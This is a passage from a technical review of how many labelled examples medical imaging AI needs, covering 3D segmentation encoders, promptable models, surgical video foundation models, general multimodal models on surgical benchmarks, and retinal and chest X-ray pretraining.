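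Three outlined scans are enough to produce usable first-draft outlines of larger organs, such as the liver (which scored 84.4), but not of the gallbladder (51.7). On heart MRI, VoxForge scored 88.1 with 40 training scans, while nnFoundation's transformer needed 160 to score 88.2, so the better encoder reduced the number of labelled scans needed by about three quarters. On the circle of Willis, a ring of small arteries at the base of the brain, VoxForge trained on 12 scans beat the same transformer trained on 118.

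VoxForge was not always the best model when few labelled scans were available. For outlining strokes on CT scans taken without contrast dye, SPECTRE led by 4.2 points with 14 training scans and by 6.2 points with 27. VoxForge overtook it only with more than 68 training scans.

None of these sweeps includes an nnU-Net trained from scratch, but *VoxForge* itself cites a finding by the developers of Curia-MAE, another 3D model, that nnU-Net still beats frozen encoders. Scores on the pancreas dataset are consistent with this. With frozen encoders, the convolutional nnFoundation scored 52.4 and VoxForge scored 59.9. Harsy's team got 61.8 by fine-tuning nnFoundation in its fixed shape and 63.7 with nnU-Net. The two studies split the scans differently, so the exact gaps mean little, but the frozen models scored lower despite having more training scans.

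A control experiment on PET scans shows how much of a frozen encoder's score can come from the decoder. VoxForge's frozen encoder, pretrained without PET, outlined tumours with a Dice score of 69.7. The same encoder with random weights, also frozen, still scored 55.2, because the decoder also receives the image itself and could learn from it. nnFoundation's frozen transformer, whose pretraining did include PET, scored 55.9. This was only 0.7 points above the random encoder, so its pretraining helped very little on this task when the weights were frozen.

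### Clicks and boxes in place of labels

Promptable models avoid the need for training labels in a different way, by relying on the user to mark each new scan. The best known is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Teuber and colleagues adapted in the experiments described earlier. One encoder turns the image into features, a second does the same for the user's click or box, and a small decoder combines the two into an outline. The user can click again to add a missed area or remove a wrong one.

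SAM works on flat images, so an organ that spans 80 slices of a CT scan needs 80 prompts. SAM 2, designed for video, keeps a memory of earlier frames, so it can carry an outline from one slice to the next if it treats the slices as frames. MedSAM and SAM-Med2D are versions of SAM fine-tuned on medical images. nnInteractive is a 3D convolutional network whose developers, like nnU-Net's, prioritized careful training over new architecture. They trained it on more than 120 labelled 3D datasets, according to the review *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026). These models therefore depend on many labels, but users don't have to supply them.

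A network learns from training labels what to look for and where it usually is. A click gives a promptable model both for one scan, since the user has already found the target. A box also gives the target's width and height. If a round organ fills a tight square box, colouring in the whole box gives a Dice of 0.88 without any model. nnU-Net is given no click or box, so its Dice should not be compared directly with a promptable model's.

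Most published tests compute the clicks and boxes from the reference outline, which makes the hint better still. Magg, ter Wee and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting with the human-touch*, tested 11 promptable models on bones and implants in 49 CT scans, first with computed prompts and then with boxes and centre points that 20 medical students placed on the same slices after training and written feedback. The best models all did worse with the students' prompts, and all were sensitive to small differences in prompt position. The students agreed well on simple wrist bones but less well on the pelvis and on implants, so the models' outlines would depend most on the user where the anatomy is complicated.

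A few clicks can still greatly improve a model's outline. In *MISeg-Agent* (2026), people placed points on 120 CT cases, and nnInteractive's Dice rose from 0.689 with one point to 0.912 with five and 0.928 with ten. ScribblePrompt, which works slice by slice, scored 0.161 with ten points and needed about 96, one on each slice, to reach 0.717.

Scores depend as much on what is being outlined as on the clicks. *SAMI3D-DW* (2026), which presents a rival model from the company Deepwise Healthcare, reports that nnInteractive scores only 0.532 with one point and 0.750 with five on the paper's own mix of anatomy and disease. The new model scores 0.576 and 0.777. Starting from a box instead of one point raises nnInteractive's score to 0.653, a bigger improvement than switching to the new model with one point.

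An outline has to be good enough for a doctor to accept. In a user study for *IMVS* (2026), nine residents corrected outlines with several interactive tools until they were satisfied. They stopped at a Dice of about 0.885, close to their agreement with one another (0.89). By that standard, five clicks were enough on average in the CT cases above, but one click was not.

### Counting hours instead of labels

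A direct comparison of promptable models with nnU-Net would have to count the user's time for both. nnU-Net needs all its outlines in advance and then runs unattended, apart from checking, while a promptable model needs none in advance but takes up somebody's time with every scan. Magg and colleagues compared promptable models only with one another, and the comparison in *IMVS* was with seven other interactive tools, so neither study shows which approach takes less of the user's time for a given quality.

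In a preliminary in-house test, *SAMI3D-DW* found that its model cut the time needed to outline tumours of the nerve disorder neurofibromatosis to about a fifteenth. At that rate, the time it takes to outline 100 training scans by hand would be enough to outline roughly 1,500 with the model's help. A research project with 300 scans should therefore probably outline them with the model, while a radiotherapy department that outlines the same organs in every patient will pass 1,500 fairly soon and is better off training nnU-Net. The radiotherapy review similarly sees nnInteractive's main value in correcting individual cases rather than in routine processing of many scans.

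The department could also use both, making its 100 training outlines with a promptable model and then training nnU-Net on them. Making the 100 outlines this way would take about as long as making seven by hand. In *nnInteractive Agent* (2026), general-purpose AI agents (Claude Code and Codex) find the target, place the prompts and correct the result, but the paper tests them on only 14 images. nnU-Net might learn the promptable model's systematic mistakes, so an expert would still need to outline the test scans by hand.

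## Which tasks in surgical video still need many labels?

In surgical video, outlining is one of the tasks that need the fewest labels. A foundation model called SURGE outlined scenes almost as well after training on one labelled operation as on eight. Its score for recognising what each instrument was doing to which tissue kept rising as the number of labelled operations increased to fourteen.

### Four tasks

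Segmentation of a surgical scene assigns every pixel to an instrument, an organ or the background. Researchers often score it by mean IoU (intersection over union). IoU is the area shared by the predicted and reference outlines divided by the total area they cover, and mean IoU averages this over the classes. IoU is usually lower than Dice for the same prediction, and an IoU of 0.77 corresponds to a Dice of about 0.87.

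Phase recognition names the stage of the operation. MultiBypass140, a set of 140 gastric bypass videos, has 12 phases.

In triplet recognition, a model names an instrument, a verb and a target, such as "hook, dissect, gallbladder". Several triplets can occur at once, and a prediction is correct only if all three parts are correct. The standard dataset, CholecT50, covers 50 gallbladder removals with 6 instruments, 10 verbs and 15 targets. It uses 100 of the 900 possible combinations. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the triplets.

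The fourth task is judging the Critical View of Safety, a check surgeons make when removing a gallbladder. It has three criteria: only two structures lead into the gallbladder, its lower part is free of the liver, and the triangle of tissue beside it is clear of fat. A surgeon who skips the check may cut the bile duct by mistake.

### How far one labelled video goes

Florian Stilz and colleagues introduced SURGE in *A Surgical Foundation Model Reveals Task-Dependent Label Efficiency* (2026). Maier (2026) describes the work in detail in *Where More Labels Stop Helping*. SURGE comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 841 million parameters. The team started both from DINOv3's weights and continued self-supervised training on more than 30 million surgical frames, sampled once per second from over 8,000 hours of video. They then froze the encoder and trained linear probes for 15 benchmarks, using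 from one labelled video to the full training set.

The larger model gave these results:

| Task | Operation | Score with one video | Score with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (mean IoU) | Prostate removal | 76.68% | Almost unchanged with 8 |
| Phase (F1) | Gastric bypass | 74.04% | Flat |
| Triplets (mAP) | Prostate removal | 20.30 | About 38 with 14 |

The Critical View of Safety behaved like the triplets and improved only slowly as labels were added.

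Going from one video to fourteen is 3.8 doublings, so each doubling added 4 to 5 points to the triplet score on average. If that rate continued, reaching 50 mAP would take more than 80 labelled operations, and CholecT50 has only 50.

A flat curve doesn't mean that a task is solved. Segmentation stayed near 77%, so more labels for a linear probe won't fix the remaining errors in the outlines. In the error model used earlier, the error is already close to its floor, which is well above zero.

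A foundation model can still do better than a dedicated one on tasks where performance improves slowly as labels are added. On recognising interactions between instruments and anatomy, the larger SURGE model scored 41.40 mAP, against 32.87 for the best models built for individual datasets. Its normalised area under the label-efficiency curve was 0.914, compared with 0.769 for the strongest baselines, and with one to three labelled videos it was 0.757 against 0.624. So the foundation model needed fewer labels on the hard tasks too, but one labelled video was still not enough.

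SURGE's phase result is surprisingly good and needs replication. *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures* (2026) reports few-shot phase recognition on MultiBypass140 for eight encoders, several of them pretrained on surgery. The best F1 was only 35%, although accuracy reached about 65%, which suggests that the models missed the shorter phases. The two studies may well have used different splits and averaged F1 differently, so SURGE's 74% isn't necessarily twice as good. Still, one video may not be enough for a hospital's own phases.

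The work needed to label one video also varies greatly by task. According to *INCISE* (2026), a medical student needs about 25 minutes to outline one surgical frame. At that rate, 100 frames from one operation would take about 42 hours. Marking the phases of the same operation means noting perhaps a dozen start times.

### Could the test itself produce these curves?

Stilz and colleagues call the difference a reasoning gap, meaning that models need few labels for perception but many for reasoning about the scene. There are also more mundane explanations, some more convincing than others.

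A linear probe has few weights to fit, so its performance might level off early on any task. The team checked this by adapting more of the network. Scores rose by 6.4 mAP on Endoscapes, a dataset for the Critical View of Safety, and by 15.5 mAP on CholecT50 triplets, but the curves kept the same shape. The probe is therefore unlikely to have caused the gap, though freezing the encoder clearly lowered the scores.

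Maier suggests that the hard tasks may have denser and more structured annotation. Density alone doesn't explain the difficulty very well, because segmentation has by far the most labels per frame and was the easiest task. CholecT50 also has both phase and triplet labels at the same rate of one frame per second, according to *Surgical Video Understanding with Alignment-Preserving Temporal Adaptation and Action Triplet Text Alignment*. Structure is a more plausible explanation, because the 100 triplets far outnumber the 12 phases and most of them are rare.

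Class imbalance alone could produce a rising curve. Suppose a triplet occurs in one operation in ten. One training video has a 10% chance of containing it, and a set of fourteen has a 77% chance. The average score would climb with every added video even if the model needed to see each triplet only once. Most organs and phases appear in every operation of the same kind, so one video covers nearly all of them.

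There is good evidence that rarer triplets are harder to recognise. *TriQuery*, a paper presenting a model for triplet recognition, lists imbalance as one of the two main difficulties of the task. In *A Closed-Form Temporal Readout for Surgical Triplet Recognition*, Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues (2026) sorted triplets into thirds by how often they appear in the training frames. Average precision was 20 for the rarest third, 28 for the middle and 51 for the most frequent. Some of that difference comes from the measure itself, because guessing scores lower on rarer triplets. But the same models recognise instruments much better than even the most frequent triplets, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

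### The same frames, four scores

Abdi and colleagues also provide a cleaner comparison than SURGE's curves, because they score instruments, verbs, targets and whole triplets on the same frames and from the same annotations. They adapted 13 pretrained encoders with LoRA and a linear classifier, using the full training sets. They then added their own method, STRIDE, which needs no extra labels. It averages a model's features and predictions over windows of 2, 8 and 32 seconds and fits a simple regression to the result. The table gives average precision on CholecT50 for two of the encoders and two models designed for triplets.

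| Model | Frames it uses | Instrument | Verb | Target | Whole triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Current | 88.9 | 66.0 | 47.8 | 33.0 |
| DINOv3 with STRIDE | Current and earlier | 91.7 | 68.8 | 51.6 | 36.8 |
| SPIRIT-TS (dedicated) | Current and earlier | 94.6 | 69.4 | 50.3 | 41.3 |
| TrackMAE with STRIDE | Earlier and later too | 93.4 | 72.8 | 54.1 | 43.0 |
| CurConMix+ (dedicated) with STRIDE | Earlier and later too | 92.8 | 70.7 | 52.7 | 41.3 |

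In the same frame, DINOv3 recognises the instrument far better than the target, which is the tissue being acted on. Identifying the target is harder than naming the organs in view, and the instrument often covers it. The encoder was adapted and both labels come from the same triplets, so neither a frozen encoder nor a difference in annotation density can explain the gap.

Part of the gap comes from the number and rarity of the classes. On ProstaTD, a prostatectomy dataset with 10 targets instead of 15, DINOv3 scores 64.5 on targets. But ProstaTD has similar numbers of instruments (7) and verbs (10), and DINOv3 still scores 91.1 on instruments and only 69.0 on verbs.

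Models sometimes need more frames rather than more labels. Grasping and retracting can look identical in a still image, and STRIDE raised DINOv3's triplet score by 3.8 points only by adding information from recent frames. However, this also increased the average delay in detecting the start of an interaction from 6.4 to 9.3 seconds across seven models that use no future frames.

The labels are also less reliable for the harder parts. In *OmniRAS* (2026), annotators of gallbladder videos had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.763 for instruments, 0.557 for verbs and 0.445 for targets. Agreement was strong when the researchers let timings differ by only half a second either way, so the annotators mostly disagreed about when an action began or ended. Such noise slows learning and lowers the score that even a perfect model could get.

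Triplets probably need many labels for all of these reasons, but mainly because they are rare and the interaction is hard to see. Plotting each triplet's score against the number of training videos that contain it would help to separate these two causes. If rarity were the main cause, the curves would flatten after one or two videos.

For live use, where only past frames are available, the dedicated SPIRIT-TS is still 4.5 points ahead of DINOv3 with STRIDE. With the whole video available, TrackMAE, a general video encoder, leads CurConMix+ by 1.7 points, barely above the 1.6 points that Abdi and colleagues treat as noise. With full labels, adapted foundation models and specialised designs therefore perform similarly on triplet recognition. The specialised designs also start from pretrained encoders.

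The results differ for surgical phases. *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026) paired each encoder with the same temporal network. The two larger DINOv3 models beat I3D, a supervised video network common in earlier surgical work, in all five folds. The smallest DINOv3 model performed about as well as I3D.

### General models without surgical training

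A hospital with no labels could show a frame to a general multimodal model and ask what is happening. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, tested this with SurgKnowBench, a benchmark of 376,602 samples from 11 public datasets covering seven kinds of operation. They gave 17 models the list of possible answers but no surgical training.

The two commercial models were GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The open general models were three sizes of InternVL2.5, InternVL3-14B, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, three versions of Qwen3-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 27B. The medical models were HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B, Lingshu-32B and MedGemma-27B. These are small or older models, and Maier (2026) notes in *How to Train a Surgeon?* that the agent tests described below do not include the most capable current models. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the best general models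 can do now.

| Task | Best model | Its score | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting instruments (macro-F1) | Qwen3-VL-32B | 26.1% | 13.5% |
| Recognising actions (macro-F1) | GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 17.6% |
| Whole triplets (macro-F1) | InternVL2.5-78B | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Phase (accuracy) | HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B | 24.8% | 29.9% |
| Critical View of Safety (kappa) | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.08 | 0 |

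Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The phase figures are averages over seven datasets. On five of them, at least one model scored higher than always giving the most common answer would, usually by a few points, but no model did so on average.

SURGE's 74% for phases after one labelled video suggests that the labels supply information these models lack, namely where one phase ends and the next begins. Those boundaries differ between datasets, and a list of phase names doesn't specify them.

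On triplets, the best model's F1 was 34.5% for instruments, 23.5% for verbs and 15.1% for targets, compared with 15.7%, 10.3% and 6.8% for random guessing. The model scored a little over twice the random level on all three, so the ordering here may be due only to the number of possible answers, although it looks like the ordering that Abdi and colleagues found.

On the safety check, three models reached 71.2% accuracy by giving each criterion its most common score in every case, so their kappa was 0. GPT-4o-mini and Lingshu-32B were right only 15.6% and 9.4% of the time, below the 32.8% for random guessing, because they often marked criteria as met when the experts had not. In an operating theatre, this is more dangerous than marking a met criterion as unmet.

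### What tools and a library added

Zhang and colleagues then tested 16 of the models as agents on 952 hard cases, in an environment called SurgAgentGym. An agent could use SAM 2 to outline and number regions of the image, or search a library of 74,315 passages, video clips and case records from textbooks, guidelines, tutorials and annotated operations.

The simplest comparison, between the original answers and the agents' answers, is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the hard cases by how badly a panel of open models had done on them. Those models therefore had little room to get worse. In action recognition, all 14 open models improved, while the two commercial models, which were not on the panel, lost 17.7 and 7.6 points. The agents also had different prompts.

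A better test kept the prompt the same and only switched the tools on or off, for five of the open models.

| Task | Change with tools, in points |
|---|---|
| Recognising actions | +4.6 to +26.2 |
| Detecting instruments | +1.4 to +9.7 |
| Phase | +0.3 to +3.7 |
| Whole triplets | −2.2 to +3.0 |
| Critical View of Safety (kappa × 100) | −13.5 to +6.3 |

Tools helped most with recognising actions and instruments, and gave no consistent benefit for triplets or the safety check. The large gains started from a very low level. On the hard cases, the best agent scored 27.6% for actions, which is still below the 30.0% from always giving the most common answer.

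The tools sometimes made results worse. GPT-4o-mini recognised "hold", the most common action, in 76% of cases without tools and in 7% as an agent with them. SAM 2, one of the tools, had returned no usable regions in at least 90% of its attempts at action recognition. On the safety check, guideline text sometimes led an agent to abandon a correct reading of the image.

Stronger general models already seem to contain a good deal of surgical knowledge. *SurgAtlas* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter model trained on surgical video with general models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a language model to grade the answers. The surgical model scored higher overall, but the GPT-5 family scored about 10 points higher on explaining why a surgeon performs a manoeuvre. "Reasoning gap" may therefore be the wrong name for what SURGE's curves show, because general models can often explain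 a step once it has been identified. Models need labels mainly to learn to recognise which instrument is doing what to which tissue.

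## Does the pretraining have to be on medical images?

The pretraining usually doesn't have to be on medical images if a team fine-tunes the whole network and its images look something like photographs. Medical pretraining matters more when the encoder stays frozen, or when the images differ from photographs as much as microscope slides do.

Because many medical foundation models, including SURGE, are general models with further training on medical images, few teams have to choose between general and medical pretraining. In practice, they need to know how much the medical pretraining adds to the general pretraining.

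### RETFound's original claim

Retinal imaging is a good test case because it has a well-known specialist model, RETFound, and large public datasets. In *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) reported that RETFound consistently beat several other models at diagnosing eye disease and at predicting heart failure and heart attacks, while using fewer labelled examples.

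Zhou and colleagues pretrained their model on 904,170 fundus photographs (colour photographs of the back of the eye) and 736,442 OCT scans (greyscale cross-sections of the retina). Most of these images came from the records of diabetic patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

RETFound was trained on 1.4 million natural images before it was trained on retinal images (*Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific*, 2025). Comparing it with an ImageNet model therefore mainly tests what the retinal images added. In a 2022 study, *Predicting Systemic Health Features from Retinal Fundus Images Using Transfer-Learning-Based Artificial Intelligence*, a model pretrained only on retinal images had a mean AUROC of 0.65 across 12 patient characteristics, including gender and ethnicity, against 0.78 for one pretrained on ImageNet.

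### A small general model catches up

Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, tested RETFound against general models on four tasks. For each task with fundus photographs, they trained 12 models, eight from pretrained weights and four from scratch, and updated every weight. The strongest general model overall was SwinV2-tiny, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, which has 27.6 million parameters compared with RETFound's 303 million. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

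| Task | Images | Pretrained, average | From scratch, average | SwinV2-tiny | Best RETFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), 3 grades | 2,264 | 98.1 | 87.4 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Eight categories on OCT | 24,000 | 96.9 | 91.8 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Glaucoma, 3 classes | 114,381 | 90.7 | 81.5 | 93.2 | 92.6 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, 5 grades | 143,669 | 67.1 | 48.7 | 69.6 | 71.2 |

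On the smallest dataset, pretraining raised average accuracy by 10.7 points, but SwinV2-tiny gained 20.3 points while ConvNeXtV2-tiny, a convolutional network of similar size, gained only 4.2. SwinV2-tiny's lead over RETFound on that task is equivalent to classifying about one more photograph correctly.

The from-scratch networks were probably weak baselines. On the retinopathy task, with about 115,000 labelled photographs for training, pretraining raised average AUROC from 0.813 to 0.913. Raghu and colleagues, with a similar number of retinal photographs, gained at most 0.003 from ImageNet weights. The two tasks aren't identical, but Isztl and colleagues used almost no data augmentation, and three of their four from-scratch networks were transformers, which need a lot of training data. The comparison between SwinV2-tiny and RETFound doesn't depend on those networks.

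### Where RETFound earned its cost

RETFound had the highest accuracy only at grading diabetic retinopathy, where its lead of 1.5 percentage points would mean about 15 more correct grades per 1,000 photographs. SwinV2-tiny had a slightly higher F1 on that task (0.702 against 0.700). On glaucoma, SwinV2-tiny had the higher accuracy, but RETFound had the higher AUROC and F1. Which of the two models did better therefore depends on the measure for both tasks.

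The retinopathy result also fits poorly with the original claim about labels, because RETFound won on the dataset with the most labels, not the one with the fewest. Overlap between its pretraining images and the test images may have helped it. The original RETFound's pretraining images included about 89,000 photographs from EyePACS, a public collection that also supplies part of the retinopathy dataset. The winning version is newer and was pretrained with DINOv2's method. If its developers used the EyePACS photographs again, it had already trained on some of the test images, without their labels. The older version, pretrained by masked reconstruction, did not make the top five.

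Isztl and colleagues ran each model once, reported its best validation accuracy over 100 epochs and had no outside test set, so gaps of a point or two could easily be due to chance. The journal version, *Compact vision models match domain-specific foundation models for several retinal imaging classification* (2026), has the same scores and recommends small ImageNet models as the default for most of the tasks tested.

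RETFound has a stronger case in predicting diseases outside the eye. In *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific*, fine-tuned DINOv2 models did better on diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma, but RETFound did better at predicting heart failure, heart attacks and strokes, with AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.796. That comparison drew partly on Moorfields patients, and so did RETFound's pretraining. An October 2026 review, *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, puts RETFound's AUROC for heart disease at only about 0.58 to 0.64 on UK Biobank, a separate British cohort, and notes that established risk scores do better without any image. (The review also says that the pretraining images came from UK Biobank, but Zhou and colleagues list none from there.)

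Other studies from 2026 have had mixed results. In *Classification of Inherited Retinal Diseases Using Artificial Intelligence Models for Fundus Autofluorescence*, RETFound was better than a vision transformer with ImageNet weights at distinguishing inherited eye diseases, which the researchers attribute to their small training set. However, a vision transformer is a weak baseline when there is little data, and ordinary ResNets also did well on several of the diseases.

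*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) reports the opposite result. Fine-tuned on the same photographs, RETFound scored below every convolutional system, although its 1.5-point deficit to a vote of three networks could be due to chance. On two outside collections it trailed the vote by 9 to 10 points. On a third, a glaucoma dataset, it ranked patients about as well as the vote did (AUROC 0.816 against 0.807), but its balanced accuracy was only 0.534 because its cut-off flagged 99% of the people with glaucoma and 92% of those without.

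The October review concludes that RETFound's advantage is clearest when labels are scarce and narrows or disappears when they are plentiful. Theory predicts this, but the results of Isztl and colleagues don't show it, and they did not test smaller subsets of their datasets. *A General Model for Retinal Segmentation and Quantification* (2026) plots performance against the amount of labelled data for outlining blood vessels and the optic disc. Its model, RetSAM, matched or beat RETFound's results with 5% of the annotations. RetSAM's developers built it to outline retinal structures, so its lower need for annotations may come more from the task it was trained on than from the kind of images.

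### How far is too far from a photograph?

ImageNet pretraining removed a larger share of errors on OCT scans (63%) than on the fundus tasks of glaucoma (49%) and retinopathy (36%), even though OCT scans, unlike fundus images, are not colour photographs. Isztl and colleagues argue that ImageNet features transfer less well to OCT, citing a gain of only 5.2 points there, compared with 9.1 to 18.4 on the fundus tasks. But networks trained from scratch already scored 91.8% on OCT, which left little room for improvement.

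A better test varies the pretraining images and keeps the method the same. DINOv3 allows this because one version was trained on web photographs and another on 493 million satellite images. In *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (2026), the satellite version beat the web-photograph version at classifying both ordinary and ultra-widefield retinal photographs. It also beat two versions of RETFound on the ordinary ones. It was better at outlining all eight layers of the retina on OCT, and 4.1% better at outlining capillaries in high-magnification images.

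Satellite images show branching rivers and roads, which may be why the features learned from them carry over to blood vessels. At classifying OCT scans, however, the satellite version came last and the RETFound pretrained on OCT came first. So a pretraining collection's subject matter is a poor guide to its usefulness, and the ranking can change between two tasks on the same kind of scan.

The pretraining method can matter more than the images. *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (2026) compares frozen encoders on photographs that show most of the retina at once. DINOv3 detected diabetic retinopathy with an AUROC of 0.903, compared with about 0.81 for two older ImageNet encoders. An encoder pretrained on retinal images by masked reconstruction graded the disease's severity better than chance but far worse than every general encoder.

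The researchers warn that this encoder also differed from the others in size, architecture and training. An ImageNet encoder pretrained by masked reconstruction had trouble separating neighbouring grades too, which fits Harsy and colleagues' explanation of why masked reconstruction made their classifier worse.

Specialist models have a clearer lead on images that look less like everyday photographs. *When Specialization Helps (and Hurts)* (2026) found that retinal foundation models adapted better than general ones to angiography, in which an injected dye makes the eye's blood vessels glow. The head and neck cancer study and Liu and colleagues also found that general-purpose features do poorly on pathology slides.

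### What more chest X-rays buy

RAD-DINO was pretrained on about 840,000 chest X-rays, far fewer images than the web photographs used to train DINOv3. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of pretraining on more medical images. They continued the pretraining of RAD-DINO and of MedImageInsight, a CLIP-style medical encoder, on 30,000 to 3.5 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic. They then froze each encoder and trained a small classifier on its features, using the same labelled images each time.

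For 19 findings plus "no finding", the average area under the precision-recall curve followed a power law:

score = α × x^k

Here x is the number of pretraining X-rays, and k was 0.012 for MedImageInsight and 0.004 for RAD-DINO. Pretraining on ten times as many X-rays therefore raised the score by about 2.8% for MedImageInsight and 0.9% for RAD-DINO. With all 3.5 million, MedImageInsight rose from 0.503 to 0.528 and RAD-DINO from 0.496 to 0.504. If the trend continued, reaching 0.55 with MedImageInsight would take about 30 times as many X-rays, or over 100 million.

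Gains on some findings were larger than the averages. MedImageInsight's score for rib fractures rose from 0.451 to 0.518, and its score for pneumothorax from 0.768 to 0.816. For rib fractures, 30,000 of the hospital's own X-rays were enough to beat the public version of MedImageInsight, while RAD-DINO needed 100,000. The full set took 1,300 chip-hours, but the run with 30,000 took about 11 (20 minutes on 32 high-end graphics chips), which a large hospital could easily afford.

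Other tasks needed more X-rays. Detecting tubes and catheters took about 100,000, or 50,000 when the researchers added labels for the tubes to MedImageInsight's pretraining. For writing reports, neither encoder beat its public version on the standard measure of findings with fewer than a million X-rays.

The benefit was also partly limited to the hospital's own X-rays. On VinDr-CXR, the public collection from elsewhere, MedImageInsight improved from 0.520 to 0.589 after the full extra training, but RAD-DINO fell from 0.602 to 0.577. Ilse and colleagues suggest that RAD-DINO lost features that had suited the outside images. The experiment started from encoders that were already medical and used up to 1.5 million labelled X-rays for the classifiers, so it gives little evidence about a hospital that has few labels and a general encoder. It does show that a hospital's own unlabelled images can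 be more useful than a bigger public collection.

### Surgical pretraining or a few unfrozen layers?

*OmniRAS* examined the same question for video. It continued the pretraining of V-JEPA-2.1, a general video encoder with about 2 billion parameters, on roughly 2,650 hours of surgical video. It then compared the result with the original encoder, first with both frozen and then with the last four blocks of each, about 8% of the weights, unfrozen.

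| Task | General, frozen | Surgical, frozen | General, adapted | Surgical, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phases of prostate removal (mAP) | 82.4 | 82.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| Shorter steps of the same operations (mAP) | 56.8 | 54.5 | 57.6 | 57.9 |
| Triplets in gallbladder removal (mAP) | 30.0 | 31.2 | 34.9 | 37.7 |
| Phases of gallbladder removal (F1) | 23.8 | 44.9 | 44.4 | 47.9 |

When both encoders were frozen, the surgical one matched or trailed the general one on prostate removal, and its small lead on triplets was within the variation between runs. Unfreezing four blocks of the general encoder added 4.9 points on triplets, and surgical pretraining added another 2.8. Most of the total gain therefore came from adapting the encoder to the task.

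The last row, which uses an earlier surgical version, is an apparent exception. Surgical pretraining nearly doubled the frozen score, but the general encoder reached almost the same score once the team fine-tuned four of its blocks. The frozen gain may also partly reflect familiar equipment and surgeons, because most of these gallbladder videos and 427 hours of the pretraining video are the team's own.

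The main pretraining run took 1,728 node-hours on a supercomputer, and the encoder lost some general ability. Its accuracy on a test of everyday actions fell from 60.3% to 53.8%, even though the training data included general video to limit forgetting. A team with one surgical task and some labels would probably do better to fine-tune the general encoder. A hospital that wants one frozen encoder for many tasks has more reason to do the extra pretraining.

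A general model did poorly without adaptation. Claude Opus 5, given only a few examples, scored 13.9 mAP on the triplets, against 42.6 for a combination of fully fine-tuned *OmniRAS* models. It did reasonably well on instruments (72.2) but much worse on targets (35.1).

### A photo editor for CT scans

An extreme case comes from CT scans of people with metal implants, which block and scatter X-rays and leave bright and dark streaks across the image. In *Leveraging Image Editing Foundation Models for Data-Efficient CT Metal Artifact Reduction*, Emirdagi, Kurt and colleagues (2026) removed the streaks with Qwen-Image-Edit, a 20-billion-parameter model for editing ordinary pictures. They adapted it with LoRA on 16 to 128 pairs of slices, one slice in each pair with the streaks and one without.

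Without adaptation, the model failed completely. It treated the streaks as parts of everyday objects and generated a waffle in one scan and a petri dish in another. Training on 16 pairs was enough to stop this. The table compares the model with OSCNet+, the best of three specialist networks, on 1,000 test slices.

| Model | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
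|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCNet+ | 37.7 | 0.883 | 31.6 | 0.153 |
| Editor, not adapted | 4.2 | 0.133 | 193.7 | 0.371 |
| Editor, 16 pairs | 28.3 | 0.827 | 7.2 | 0.123 |
| Editor, 128 pairs | 31.6 | 0.872 | 5.8 | 0.106 |
| Editor, 128 pairs and clean reference slices | 34.6 | 0.883 | 4.9 | 0.093 |
| The same, average of ten outputs | 35.5 | 0.897 | 5.3 | 0.097 |

The specialist did clearly better on PSNR, which measures pixel-by-pixel error on a logarithmic scale. Even the best version of the editor had about 1.7 times the specialist's mean squared error. The editor scored higher on SSIM, which compares local structure, but only after the researchers gave it clean slices from five other people and averaged ten outputs. Its lead was large on FID and LPIPS, which use a neural network's features to measure, respectively, how realistic images are and how closely they resemble the originals. Versions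 of both measures based on radiology images gave the same ranking.

The measure on which the editor did worse may matter more for diagnosis, because a generative model can fill a damaged region with convincing tissue that isn't there. FID doesn't penalise this as long as the result resembles real scans. No radiologist rated the images, and all the implants were simulated. The specialist models also ran with their published weights, so we don't know how they would have done if trained on the same 128 pairs. The result is good evidence that a general model can learn to produce realistic CT images from very few examples, but much weaker evidence that it restores the right anatomy.

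### Resolution and model size

Some apparent effects of medical pretraining may be due to image size. Emirdagi and colleagues found that clean reference slices raised the editing model's PSNR by 3.0 when it received each slice at full size. When they shrank all the slices to half the width and height to fit them into one picture, PSNR was 3.4 lower than with no references, although the crowded layout may also have lowered the score.

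Judging by the model names in the retinal comparison, SwinV2-tiny takes images of 256 × 256 pixels and most of its general rivals take 224 × 224. The 31% difference in pixel count could matter because the earliest signs of disease are tiny red dots. On chest X-rays, RAD-DINO was better than MedImageInsight at helping a language model report misplaced tubes (an F1 of 41.3 against 33.2 with report-only pretraining). Ilse and colleagues credit RAD-DINO's pretraining method, but RAD-DINO also represented each X-ray at 1,369 positions, while MedImageInsight used 289.

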